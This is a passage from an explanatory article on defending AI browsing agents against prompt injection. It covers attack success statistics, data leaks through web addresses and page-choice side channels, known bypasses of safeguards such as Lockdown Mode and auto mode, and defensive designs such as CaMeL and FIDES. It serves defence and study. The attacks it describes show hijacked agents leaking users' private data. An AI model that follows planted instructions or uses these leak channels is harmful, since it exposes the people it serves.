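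The results don't show that Fable 5.1 on its own is almost immune, because the filter had already removed the requests that looked most like hacking, and those requests may have contained the strongest attacks. To find out how Fable would have handled them, Gray Swan would have to run the same attacks with the filter off, which Anthropic no longer allows outside testers to do.

The substitution also affected the browsing results. Anthropic's browser test has 110 scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Without safeguards, 29 of the 1,100 attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded (2.64%). Opus 4.8 replaced Fable in 11% of the attempts, and 20 of the 29 successes were among these, a success rate of roughly 17%. When Fable was not replaced, the rate was a little under 1%.

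Anthropic's filter against one kind of harm thus made another more likely, because it passed work to a model that is easier to fool. This effect did not appear on Gray Swan's benchmark, where Fable and its substitutes had almost identical rates. Anthropic is working on how its filters interact. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2, released in November, still passes blocked cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, but that such blocks fell by about 60% in early testing. The older model should therefore have fewer chances to fail.

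### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

Measured rates for repeated attempts are usually lower than the formula gives. The table compares the two for three of Anthropic's models. The Opus 4.5 results come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. The Opus 4.6 results come from VentureBeat and are for the model operating a computer through its screen without safeguards.

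| Model | Success rate for one attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 200 | almost 100% | 78.6% |

The formula is inaccurate because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. If every scenario in a test has a 5% success rate per attempt, an attacker who makes 100 attempts at each will break more than 99% of them. If a tenth of the scenarios have a 50% rate and the rest can't be broken, the average is still 5%, but the attacker will never break more than a tenth. Real tests fall between these extremes, so the measured curve rises quickly at first and then flattens.

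Attackers differ as well. In a competition that Gray Swan held in November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts against 26 models, an average of more than 1,200 each. Overall, 2.8% of attempts succeeded. If every attempt had had the same chance, practically anyone who made 1,200 of them would have succeeded at least once. Only 1,179 people did. Some of the others probably gave up early, but skill must have mattered too. (Gray Swan's competitions collect jailbreaks as well as prompt injections, so 2.8% is not a rate for prompt injection alone.)

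The flattening offers limited reassurance, because an average of 5% can include a few tasks on which the attacker succeeds half the time. If Alice often asks for one of those tasks, her risk is far above the average. The formula can also underestimate the risk, because it assumes that the attacker learns nothing from failure. An adaptive attacker's tenth attempt may have a better chance than the first.

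### One page and a million users

A success rate can also be misleading when many people use the same model. Anthropic gives the example of an attacker who sends an email with a planted instruction to a thousand inboxes. The email can compromise every agent that summarises it. An attacker who plants the instruction in a web page doesn't have to send it to anyone, because anyone's agent may visit the page.

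Suppose a million people's agents read a hostile page and the attack success rate is 0.1%. If the agents' responses were independent, about 1,000 people would lose their data. The number would almost always be between 900 and 1,100, which is predictable enough for an insurer to plan for.

Now suppose all the agents run the same model and respond to a given page in the same way. A page chosen at random then has a 99.9% chance of harming nobody and a 0.1% chance of harming all one million users, so the average is still 1,000 victims per page.

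An attacker can test pages privately and publish a successful one. At a success rate of 0.1%, testing 3,000 independently written pages gives a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. The low rate makes the attacker's preparation longer and more expensive, but it gives the million users very little protection once that page is published.

Real agents fall between these two cases. Models choose their words partly at random, and users ask for different things. In the ten browser scenarios where Fable 5.1 failed without safeguards, 29 of 100 attacks succeeded, which suggests that an attack that works once will often fail the next time. A page that succeeded at that rate would still compromise the agents of about 290,000 of the million users. Switching to another company's model may not help, since the attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark were selected because they transfer between models.

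The same uniformity helps the defender, but only after someone notices the attack. A company can then retrain a probe or block a page for all its users at once, whereas the owners of older software often had to install each fix themselves.

### What a result of zero means

With auto mode on, none of the 1,100 attempts in Anthropic's browser test succeeded against Fable 5.1, and no attempts succeeded against Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 either. Of the current results, these are the closest to Alice's situation, because the agents were browsing and had the protections that Anthropic gives its customers.

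The bound of 3/n for n independent failures, known as the rule of three, follows from asking how high p could be while still leaving a 5% chance of seeing no successes:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

With n = 1,100 attempts, the bound is 3/1,100, or about 0.27%. But the test has only 110 different scenarios, and the ten attempts at each scenario are not independent. Counting each scenario once raises the bound to 3/110, or about 2.7%.

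In the test without safeguards, the 29 successes among 1,100 attempts fell in only ten scenarios. If they had been spread at random, they would have touched about 26. Attempts on the same scenario are therefore strongly correlated, so the cautious bound of 2.7% is the better guide to the share of tasks that an attacker of this kind might break.

Each bound applies only to attacks from the same source as the ones tested. For the browser test, Anthropic's testers developed the attacks against Opus 4.7, an older model, then used them on newer models without adjusting them to get past auto mode. In late 2025, by contrast, the browser test for Opus 4.5 used an attacker that adapted to each environment over 100 attempts, and the rate with the improved safeguards was 1.4%. The fall from 1.4% to zero therefore reflects both better defences and a less adaptable attacker, and nobody can tell from the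 published figures how much each contributed. The attacker had the most practice in the coding test, where the rates were much higher.

A later attack on auto mode showed how little a test with no successful attacks can predict. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside firm. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each against Claude Code in auto mode, and no attack succeeded. By the rule of three, the true success rate should have been below 0.42% counting attempts, or 4.2% counting scenarios. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for auto mode. It began with an ordinary request to summarise a web page, and it succeeded roughly 60% to 80% of the time. His sample was small, but even a rough estimate that high is far above both bounds. The bounds applied only to attacks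 from the collection the firm had tested, and Rehberger's was not one of them.

A score of zero is still useful. The attacks in Anthropic's browser test had succeeded against Fable 5.1 without safeguards in ten scenarios, and auto mode stopped them in all ten. Many criminals reuse published methods, and the hostile pages Google found on the public web were mostly crude. An assistant that scores zero will probably resist most pages of that kind that Alice visits this year. But the score sets no upper limit on the chance that her account number will leak through a page that someone has written and rehearsed against her own assistant.

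## Which capabilities must be removed to get a guarantee?

The simplest way to guarantee that Alice's account number stays private is to deny her assistant one of the three capabilities in the lethal trifecta. Code outside the model has to enforce this. For example, if the software provides no tool that opens her bank account, the model can't open it, whatever it reads.

In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) considers a rule of this kind from Meta the best practical advice for developers while they lack a reliable defence against prompt injection. But removing any capability stops agents from doing some of the tasks people want them for. The guarantee also depends on the developer knowing everything that counts as private, untrusted or outside.

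### Browsing without the user's accounts

A browser agent usually has the same access as its user. The agent in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's AI browser, clicks and types inside the user's own browser, with the same context and data, according to OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). At the launch of Atlas in October 2025, OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, described a "logged out mode", in which the agent acts without the user's credentials, and recommended it for any task that doesn't need the user's accounts. Willison, who is sceptical of browser agents in general, called the mode very smart.

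In this mode, Alice's assistant can't find her account number even if it reads a hostile page and follows all its instructions. Brave's attack on Comet would have failed at the start, because it needed access to the user's Perplexity account page and Gmail inbox. The assistant can still compare flight prices, look up opening hours or summarise the news, but it can't pay with Alice's saved card, answer her email or check whether she can afford a flight.

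Logging out doesn't remove private data that reaches the model in other ways. Alice's request may itself be private, for instance if she asks for clinics that treat a particular illness. Willison points out in *45 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”* that Anthropic's Claude chat app holds private data in its memories of past conversations. A logged-out agent with such memories still has all three capabilities.

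### Reading only trusted text

An assistant that reads only text from Alice and people she trusts can keep both her account number and the ability to send messages. The monitor must check each item's source before the model sees it. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the examples of an email assistant that processes messages only from trusted senders, such as close friends, and a programming agent that works across a company's internal systems and reads only data whose authors the company can trace.

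Removing this capability rules out most web browsing. Alice's assistant could read her bank's own pages, but not a travel blog she has just found. Even inside a company, trusted text is hard to separate from the rest. Willison describes an attack by the security firm Zenity Labs on Cursor, a programming tool with an AI agent. Many companies automatically turn customer emails into tickets in the same internal system that their programmers use. A stranger could therefore email the support address, and the text could reach a programmer's agent as an internal ticket. Cursor's maker advised users to connect only to trusted content, which Willison thinks is very difficult because attackers have so many ways to get text to a model.

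### Sending nothing out

Willison thinks outside communication is usually the easiest of the three capabilities to remove. Without it, the assistant could still read Alice's bank statements and a saved travel guide and tell her which trip she could afford, but it couldn't book the trip or email a friend about it.

Many developers compromise by letting an agent contact only approved sites. Willison's collection includes several cases where data leaked through an approved site. The email program Superhuman could load images from a Google domain that also hosts online forms, and a form's owner can read whatever is submitted to it. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact Anthropic's own servers, where an attacker can also have an account. Salesforce's list included a domain whose registration had expired, so researchers bought it. All three products enforced their lists as written, but each list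 included a site where an attacker could receive data.

Controlling an agent's network traffic is necessary because checking its answers can miss leaks. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in the titles and descriptions that software collects when it previews a link. In about 89% of 480 runs, an agent based on a small open model sent private data out in web requests. This could happen even when the answer shown to the user looked harmless.

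### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta published its Agents Rule of Two on 31 October 2025. The rule drew on Willison's lethal trifecta and on a 2019 guideline for programmers working on Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome. That guideline, which Willison (2025) quotes from *Chromium Docs*, allows code to combine at most two of three things: untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege.

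Meta's rule applies until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Within one session, an agent may have no more than two of these properties:

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

"Change state" covers actions such as deleting a file or making a payment, so the rule addresses more than data theft. If a task needs all three properties, the agent must be supervised, either by a person who approves its actions or through some other reliable check. Meta's example is a travel assistant that searches the web and has access to the user's details. The user confirms every booking and payment, and the assistant opens only web addresses from trusted sources, never one it has built itself.

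An agent can also exchange one property for another during a session. In another of Meta's examples, the agent first browses the open web without private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate before it opens any internal system. Alice's assistant could likewise read the travel pages, lose its connection and only then look up her account. An instruction from a hostile page would still be in the model's input, but the assistant could not send the number. Schneider's monitor that forbids sending after a file has been read enforces the same order. A fence reverses the order by withdrawing tools once the agent has read untrusted content. Researchers have proved a theorem about that design.

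Meta originally labelled every pair of properties "safe" in its diagram. Willison objected that an agent with untrusted input and the power to change things can do harm even if it holds no private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] includes any system that matters to the user's security. An agent without [B] could therefore change things only somewhere like a sealed test environment. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

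Ayzenberg's reading resolves the objection, but it makes [B] much broader than private data. An agent that can delete Alice's photos has [B] even if it can't view them. A developer who checks only for secrets would wrongly conclude that the agent satisfies the rule.

Meta also excludes some harms, including spam and false statements in the agent's answers. In *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), the security firm Trail of Bits used planted text to make a browser agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. The agent also recommended a company that doesn't exist. Neither result required the agent to send anything to the attacker.

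Human approval weakens the guarantee because the monitor can ensure that Alice sees a question, but not that she reads it carefully. Meta acknowledges that a user may confirm a warning blindly, and that approval works poorly for background tasks. The software also has to ask at the right moments. Atlas launched with a "Watch Mode" that was supposed to pause the agent on sensitive sites if the user looked away. When Willison tried it on GitHub and a banking site, the agent kept going after he switched to another application.

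### OpenAI's check on web addresses

The attacker received Alice's number in the address of a page that the assistant opened. OpenAI built a check to prevent this kind of leak.

A program called a crawler explores the public web and records the addresses it finds. When ChatGPT is about to open an address automatically, ordinary code looks for that exact address in the crawler's records. If it is there, ChatGPT can open it; if not, the software prompts the agent to try another site or shows the user a warning. An address with Alice's account number attached would almost certainly not be in the records, because the crawler has no access to users' conversations or accounts.

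OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites and found two problems with it. Many reputable sites have links that forward a visitor to another site, which may belong to an attacker. A strict list would also produce so many warnings that people would learn to click through them.

The check, which OpenAI calls Safe Url, also covers page visits in Atlas and searches in Deep Research, ChatGPT's tool for long research tasks. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says the warning shows the user what information would be sent. Chrome's agent is similarly restricted to known public addresses.

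The check has to run everywhere to be effective, which was one of Anderson's conditions for a reference monitor. *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, a post on Johann Rehberger's security blog Embrace The Red, reports that ChatGPT's macOS and iOS apps lacked an earlier version of the check.

### How much a choice of page can reveal

In the earlier example of odd and even digits, a choice between two harmless pages revealed one fact about Alice's number. A choice among more pages reveals more, even if every address is public. Suppose an attacker can see visits to 1,024 public pages, and planted text persuades the agent to let a secret determine which one it opens. Each visit then picks out one of 1,024 possibilities, which amounts to

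log₂(1,024) = 10 bits.

A six-digit login code has a million possible values, or log₂(1,000,000) ≈ 19.9 bits. Two visits to a set of 1,024 pages can carry 20 bits, since there are 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 ordered pairs of pages, enough to give every code its own pair. In general, k visits to a set of N pages carry up to k × log₂(N) bits. An eight-digit account number needs about 26.6 bits, so three visits to the same set would be enough.

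OpenAI acknowledges this kind of leak in its technical paper, according to the blog Embrace The Red. The blog suggests that the software could stop an agent from opening the same address twice in a session. This would make the attack harder to arrange but still possible, because 1,024 × 1,023 = 1,047,552 ordered pairs would remain, more than a million. The blog also notes that requests may arrive out of order. If the attacker can't tell which visit came first, only 523,776 pairs of different pages are distinguishable, enough for about half the codes. A third visit would provide enough combinations for all of them.

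A leak of this kind affected Claude in 2026. Anthropic let Claude's page-fetching tool open an address only if the user had typed it, a search had returned it, or it appeared in a page the tool had already fetched. This kept Claude from attaching private data to an address it constructed itself. Ayush Paul showed that a site could still lead Claude through a series of links, and that the links Claude followed revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic said it had already found the problem internally. Willison reported in July that the company had stopped the tool from following links in the pages it fetched. Claude can still choose among search results, but an attacker has much less control over those.

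A monitor could limit the leak by capping the number of visits. One visit to one of the 1,024 pages would narrow a six-digit code from a million possible values to about 1,000. But a research task may involve 50 pages, and 50 such choices carry 500 bits, enough for about 60 characters of ordinary text. The timing of the visits can carry more information. A cap low enough to protect a short code would prevent most research on the live web.

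To rule out this leak, the developer has to make sure that nothing an attacker can see depends on the secret. The agent could finish all its browsing before it looks up the account number, as in Meta's example. It could also read stored copies of pages, so that the websites receive no requests.

### OpenAI's Lockdown Mode

OpenAI uses stored copies in Lockdown Mode, an optional setting for ChatGPT. It introduced the mode on 13 February 2026 for organisations such as businesses, schools and healthcare providers, and extended it to personal accounts from 4 June. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, the help page for the setting, gave these limits in early December 2026:

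| Feature | In Lockdown Mode |
|---|---|
| Web browsing | Stored pages only; search results may be missing or out of date |
| Images | ChatGPT may not show them in ordinary answers or fetch them from the web; uploading and generating images still work |
| Deep Research | Off |
| Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks on websites | Off |
| Code that ChatGPT writes in Canvas, its editing panel | No network access |
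| Files | ChatGPT can't download them for analysis but can use files the user uploads |
| Memory and shared conversations | No change |
| Codex, OpenAI's programming agent | No change to network access |

When ChatGPT opens a page in this mode, it receives a copy from OpenAI's store. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), no live request leaves the company's network. The owner of the 1,024 pages therefore sees no visit and learns nothing from the model's choice of page. This works only if the store doesn't fetch missing pages on demand, because the site's owner would see that request. Some pages must therefore be unavailable, and others will be old. Alice could ask about a country's history or last month's travel advice, but not today's fares. With Agent Mode off, ChatGPT also couldn't book the flight.

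A stored copy of a web page may still contain an attacker's text. OpenAI warns that instructions in a stored page or an uploaded file can make an answer wrong.

Private data could also leak through connected apps, which link ChatGPT to services such as email or file storage. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks both live access to outside services and actions that change something in an app when these conflict with its protections. ChatGPT's Finances feature and its shopping agents don't work at all. In organisation-managed workspaces, the mode doesn't automatically turn off every app, and administrators choose which apps and actions to allow.

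OpenAI advises those administrators not to allow any app they don't trust, or let ChatGPT write to a trusted app if an attacker might see the result, as happened with the Reddit reply in the attack on Comet. A read-only app is less likely to send data out, but it can supply private data that leaves by another route.

### "Deterministic" but not guaranteed

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that Lockdown Mode "deterministically disables certain tools and capabilities", and on its help page that the mode "does not guarantee data exfiltration cannot happen". Both statements can be true because data could still leak after those tools are disabled.

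The announcement describes what happens to particular tools. If Agent Mode is off, no web page can make the model use it, because ordinary code blocks the request. In the earlier notation for guarantees, this holds for every input x and every random choice r, provided the code is correct.

A guarantee that no data can leak would also require assuming that the disabled tools and blocked requests are the only ways data could leak. OpenAI doesn't assume this. Its help page lists remaining risks from apps that are still enabled, unforeseen combinations of capabilities, and newly discovered techniques. An administrator can inspect the apps, but nobody can list undiscovered techniques.

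Researchers at the security firm Check Point found one such way out. Clubic's *Même avec son mode de verrouillage activé, ChatGPT laissait fuiter des conversations* reports that data could leave through a part of ChatGPT that Lockdown Mode didn't monitor. In an older desktop app, this could happen without the user clicking anything. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, and Check Point confirmed that its method no longer worked. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*, published on 6 November, says the user's entire chat history could have leaked.

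The flaw didn't require the model to turn a disabled tool back on, so it doesn't contradict the claim in OpenAI's announcement. But it shows that a user can lose private data even when that claim is true. OpenAI fixed the flaw by removing the permissions that had opened this route, rather than by retraining the model to resist the attack. Rewording the planted text therefore could not reopen the route, though others may still exist.

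Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed Lockdown Mode because its restrictions don't depend on an AI system that an attacker could fool. He inferred from its existence that ChatGPT's default settings don't robustly protect against a determined attempt to steal data. OpenAI says most users don't need the mode, and Stuckey recommends it for people whose identity, work or data puts them at higher risk. Users can switch it off for a single chat, which Alice would have to do to ask ChatGPT for today's fares.

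## Can an agent keep both its private data and the web if planning and reading are separated?

Alice's assistant becomes less useful if it gives up her data, the open web or the ability to send messages. Several research groups have tried to let an agent keep all three by dividing the work between two models. One model plans and requests tool calls but never sees text that a stranger could have written. The other reads that text but has no tools, so it can't act on a planted instruction even if one takes it over.

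### Willison's two models

The idea comes from Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (LLM stands for large language model). A privileged model takes the user's request and calls tools, and a quarantined model handles untrusted content. An ordinary program, the controller, passes work between them and stores results under names such as $VAR1. If Alice asks for a summary of a web page, the steps are:

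1. The privileged model asks the controller to fetch the page.
2. The controller stores the text as $VAR1 and tells the privileged model only that $VAR1 now exists.
3. The privileged model asks for a summary of $VAR1.
4. The controller gives the page to the quarantined model and stores its answer as $VAR2.
5. The privileged model asks the controller to show $VAR2 to Alice.

The privileged model sees only the names. Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model must choose from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the answer is one of them and pass it to the privileged model.

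Willison called this solution "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. The pattern also leaves the stored values unprotected. Suppose Alice asks the assistant to email a form to a hotel, and the quarantined model has to find the hotel's address on a web page. An instruction planted on the page can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the form to $VAR2 without seeing the address stored there.

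### CaMeL

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a system called CaMeL that builds on the dual-LLM pattern and, as Willison acknowledges, addresses a flaw in it. CaMeL adds a check on where each piece of data goes. It works in five steps:

1. A planner model turns the user's request into a program in a Python-like language. It has not seen any emails, web pages or other results.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program and makes its tool calls.
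3. Where the program needs to extract something from text, it calls a quarantined reader, which returns a value.
4. The interpreter keeps a record with each value of where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls this record a capability, although it works differently from Hardy's.
5. Before a tool call, the interpreter compares the records of the values involved with a security policy, and blocks the call if it would break the policy.

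For Alice's summary, the program might be:

```
number  = bank.account_number()
page    = fetch(address_from_alice)
summary = reader("Summarise this page", page)
show(summary)
```

The planted instruction reaches the reader, which may well follow it, but the reader can only return text. No line of the program opens the attacker's address, and nothing on the page can add one. The reader also doesn't have the account number, because the program gave it only the page. The theft therefore fails before the system checks any policy.

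The policy matters when the task itself includes sending something. Suppose a hotel owes Alice a refund, and she asks the assistant to send her account number to the address on the hotel's page:

```
number    = bank.account_number()
page      = fetch(hotel_page)
recipient = reader("Find the refunds address", page)
send_email(recipient, number)
```

An instruction planted in a guest review makes the reader return the attacker's address. The program runs as written until the last line, where the interpreter blocks the email because only Alice and her bank may read the number and the recipient is neither.

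The policy would also block the email if the reader had found the hotel's real address, because it can't distinguish a correct address from a planted one when both come from the same page. The developer can have the software ask Alice to approve the email instead of blocking it, but then her account number is safe only if she notices that the address is wrong.

CaMeL can also stop some leaks in which the secret never appears in the message. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) gives the example of a program that emails the word "rich!" to an attacker if an account balance is above a threshold. CaMeL blocks the email because the decision to send it depends on the balance.

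However, Garby and colleagues found two gaps in this tracking. When a secret determines whether the program changes a variable, CaMeL marks the variable as secret only if the change happens. A variable that keeps its old value stays marked as public, even though the lack of a change also reveals something about the secret. An attacker can't write Alice's program, so they can exploit this gap only if the planner has written code that changes a variable depending on a secret. The second gap is that the interpreter doesn't track the loop that reruns a program after a failure. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can therefore reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal all of it. Garby and colleagues built an alternative whose tracking they proved sound.

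### FIDES

Microsoft's system, FIDES, is based on information-flow control, which means labelling data by secrecy and trust and checking the labels before the agent acts. As Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) explain in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, a simple label has two parts: the data is either public or secret, and either trusted or untrusted. When the agent combines data, the result takes the stricter value for each part:

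(secret, trusted) ⊔ (public, untrusted) = (secret, untrusted)

The symbol ⊔ is called a join. If Alice asks whether she can afford a trip, the answer combines her bank balance, which is secret and trusted, with a price from a web page, which is public and untrusted. The answer is therefore secret and untrusted. The assistant may show it to Alice but shouldn't send it to a stranger or use it to decide a payment.

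Labels can also list people. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text made from both. To track trust, a label lists everyone who could have written the data, so the label on the combined text lists all the possible authors of both files.

The planner's conversation also has a label, which covers everything the model has read. In a simple agent with labels, a single web page makes the conversation untrusted, and the monitor then blocks every action that requires trust. To avoid this, FIDES stores any tool result whose label is stricter than the conversation's in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The conversation stays trusted, and the planner can still pass the variable to other tools.

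Sometimes the planner's next step depends on what a variable contains. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user wants the assistant to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, add it to the calendar. The planner queries a quarantined model about whether the emails contain a request and restricts its output to yes or no. That one-bit answer is too small to hold an instruction, so the policy can let the planner read it and still act. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model puts the details into another variable, and the planner passes them to the calendar without reading them.

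The planner can also open a variable and read the full text, but the conversation then becomes untrusted and the monitor restricts what the agent may do next. CaMeL has no such option because, according to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, its plan cannot depend on what the tools return.

FIDES applies two main rules. An action with consequences must come from a trusted conversation, and data may go only to people who are allowed to read it. Suppose Alice's assistant opens the hostile page and then tries to put her account number in a web address. This breaks the first rule because the conversation is now untrusted, and the second because the attacker isn't allowed to read the number. FIDES doesn't track what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of actions, so it would not stop the agent from leaking data through which harmless pages it chooses to open.

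### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo tests agents on 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack (workplace messaging) accounts, with attacks planted in the data. Narisetty and colleagues cite CaMeL's results with OpenAI's o3, a model released in April 2025. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and none of the attacks it is designed to stop succeeded. It used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

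The loss can be much larger on some tasks. Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved its success rate on the banking tasks. Their own agent, whose checks are always on, did about as well as CaMeL did with its checks off. Attacks on their agent succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES mainly with GPT-4o, a model from May 2024. With no defence, 152 attacks succeeded, compared with none under FIDES and its rules. When FIDES hid the data but did not apply the rules, 21 attacks still succeeded, because the planner could open a variable and continue as normal. The table gives the share of tasks solved when there was no attack.

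| Environment | No defence | Labels and rules, nothing hidden | FIDES with rules | Share of tasks whose steps depend on the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% | 5.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% | 10.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% | 43.8% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% | 42.9% |

Hiding data recovered part of the performance lost under the rules, except in the travel tasks. Many of those tasks need only tools that the rules allow in an untrusted conversation, so hiding the data helped little, and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With o1, a reasoning model from December 2024, FIDES solved 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%.

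Some of the other failures were intentional, because several banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions it reads in a file, which a defence against prompt injection is meant to prevent.

A planner also does better when it has information about the rules. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* tested o3-mini, from January 2025, with no human approval available. FIDES solved 50.1% of the tasks, and Prudentia, a version that gives the planner information about the labels and rules, solved 59.1%. Prudentia also needs fewer approvals when a person is available. All the models in these tests date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results probably understate what the same designs can do now.

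Narisetty and colleagues ran a small adaptive test on Progent, the monitor with a list of permitted tool calls. Progent had reduced the average success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks to 4.2%, and a hand-written attack that took account of the defence succeeded only 2.6% of the time. This is mildly encouraging, but the test used one kind of attack and a small model. For CaMeL and FIDES, an adaptive attacker would need to look for missing labels or bugs in the tracking, like those Garby and colleagues found.

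### What each design gives up

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) describes six ways to build an agent so that untrusted text can't trigger a harmful action. Each works by making the agent less general.

| Pattern | How it works | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | The agent can't respond to what it finds |
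| Plan then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data | The agent can't add a step, and the data can still change what a planned message says |
| Map-reduce | A separate reader examines each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Details outside the restricted answer are lost, and a document can still lie about itself |
| Dual LLM | The planner refers to untrusted text only by name | The planner can't react to what the text says |
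| Code then execute | The planner writes a program, as in CaMeL | The program must provide for every step, and the data can still change its values |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its answer | The answer can't use details that were only in the prompt |

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees. They recommend building agents for narrower jobs.

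A fixed plan suits a task like summarising a page, because the same steps work whatever the page says. In open browsing, the right steps depend on what the assistant finds. If Alice asks for a quiet hotel near the station, the assistant doesn't know in advance which sites the search will return, what links they will have, or whether a hotel takes bookings through a form or only by phone. An ordinary agent copes with this by reading each page before deciding what to click, but that also lets whoever wrote the page influence the next click.

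*AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) compared the two approaches in a setting without attacks. The agent that planned one step at a time followed the human example more closely and recovered better from errors. The paper recommends full plans for highly structured, uniform sites and step-by-step planning for sites that change or depend on data.

### Planning for pages the model hasn't seen

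One solution is to write a plan with a branch for everything the agent might encounter. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) did this in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* for agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes the whole program before the agent looks at anything. As the program runs, a quarantined model describes the screen, and another quarantined call checks the description against a condition, such as whether a cookie banner is visible. The interpreter then follows the matching branch.

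These programs averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches for AgentDojo. About half of a typical plan consisted of fallbacks that the run never used.

The test used OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, had solved 109 of the automatically scored tasks without the defence, in at most 15 steps each. With fixed plans, the agent solved 31 of those 109 on the first attempt and 62 (57%) in at least one of five attempts. Foerster and colleagues emphasise the higher figure, but achieving it in practice requires a way to identify the successful attempt. Repeated attempts are also a poor option when each one might send an email or spend money.

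In tests with a smaller model, the CaMeL design used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A FIDES version used 29.6 times as many, because it called the planner again at every step with the full history.

Part of the difficulty is that clicking the same spot could open a product, buy it or delete it, depending on the page. In *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) therefore propose that websites offer agents named operations, such as searching a catalogue or adding an item to a basket. They reviewed all 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, and judged that a planner with a complete and trusted set of operations could write a program for every task in advance. For 81% of the tasks, the program would not need a model to read anything while it ran.

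This was a judgement about the tasks, not a test of an agent. Real websites also rarely offer complete operations. Even the API of WebArena's own forum software supports only 33% of the forum tasks.

The same group then built an agent of this kind, called Baya, in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). They first prepared the operations for four WebArena sites by hand. For each task, a coding model writes a program and tests it against made-up responses, and separate software then runs it on the live site. If the program fails, the coding model receives an error message with no content from the site and can revise it up to three times.

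| Agent (average of three models, except for the last two columns) | Tasks solved | Attacks that influenced the agent | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | $0.70 | 327 seconds |
| Step-by-step agent with the same operations | 66.7% | 16.2% | $0.34 | 87 seconds |
| Step-by-step agent with a browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | $0.16 | 60 seconds |

Here the safer design also solved more tasks. Chow and colleagues suggest this is because operations designed for a particular task are easier to use than general clicks, and because current models are good at writing programs. But on the site for managing an online shop, two of the three models did better using the same operations one step at a time than using Baya. The attack figures come from WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web agents, and count any attack that influenced the agent's behaviour. Attackers fully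 achieved their goal far less often, at most 5.6% of the time for any combination of agent, model and site.

The costs in the table don't include preparing each site, which someone has to repeat when the site changes. Chow and colleagues still prefer step-by-step agents for sites that change often, exploratory tasks, and tasks that span many sites. Alice's hotel search is exploratory and spans many sites that change often. Baya also doesn't restrict where a program sends data, so it would need something like CaMeL's policy to stop the refund email.

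### Hiding part of the page

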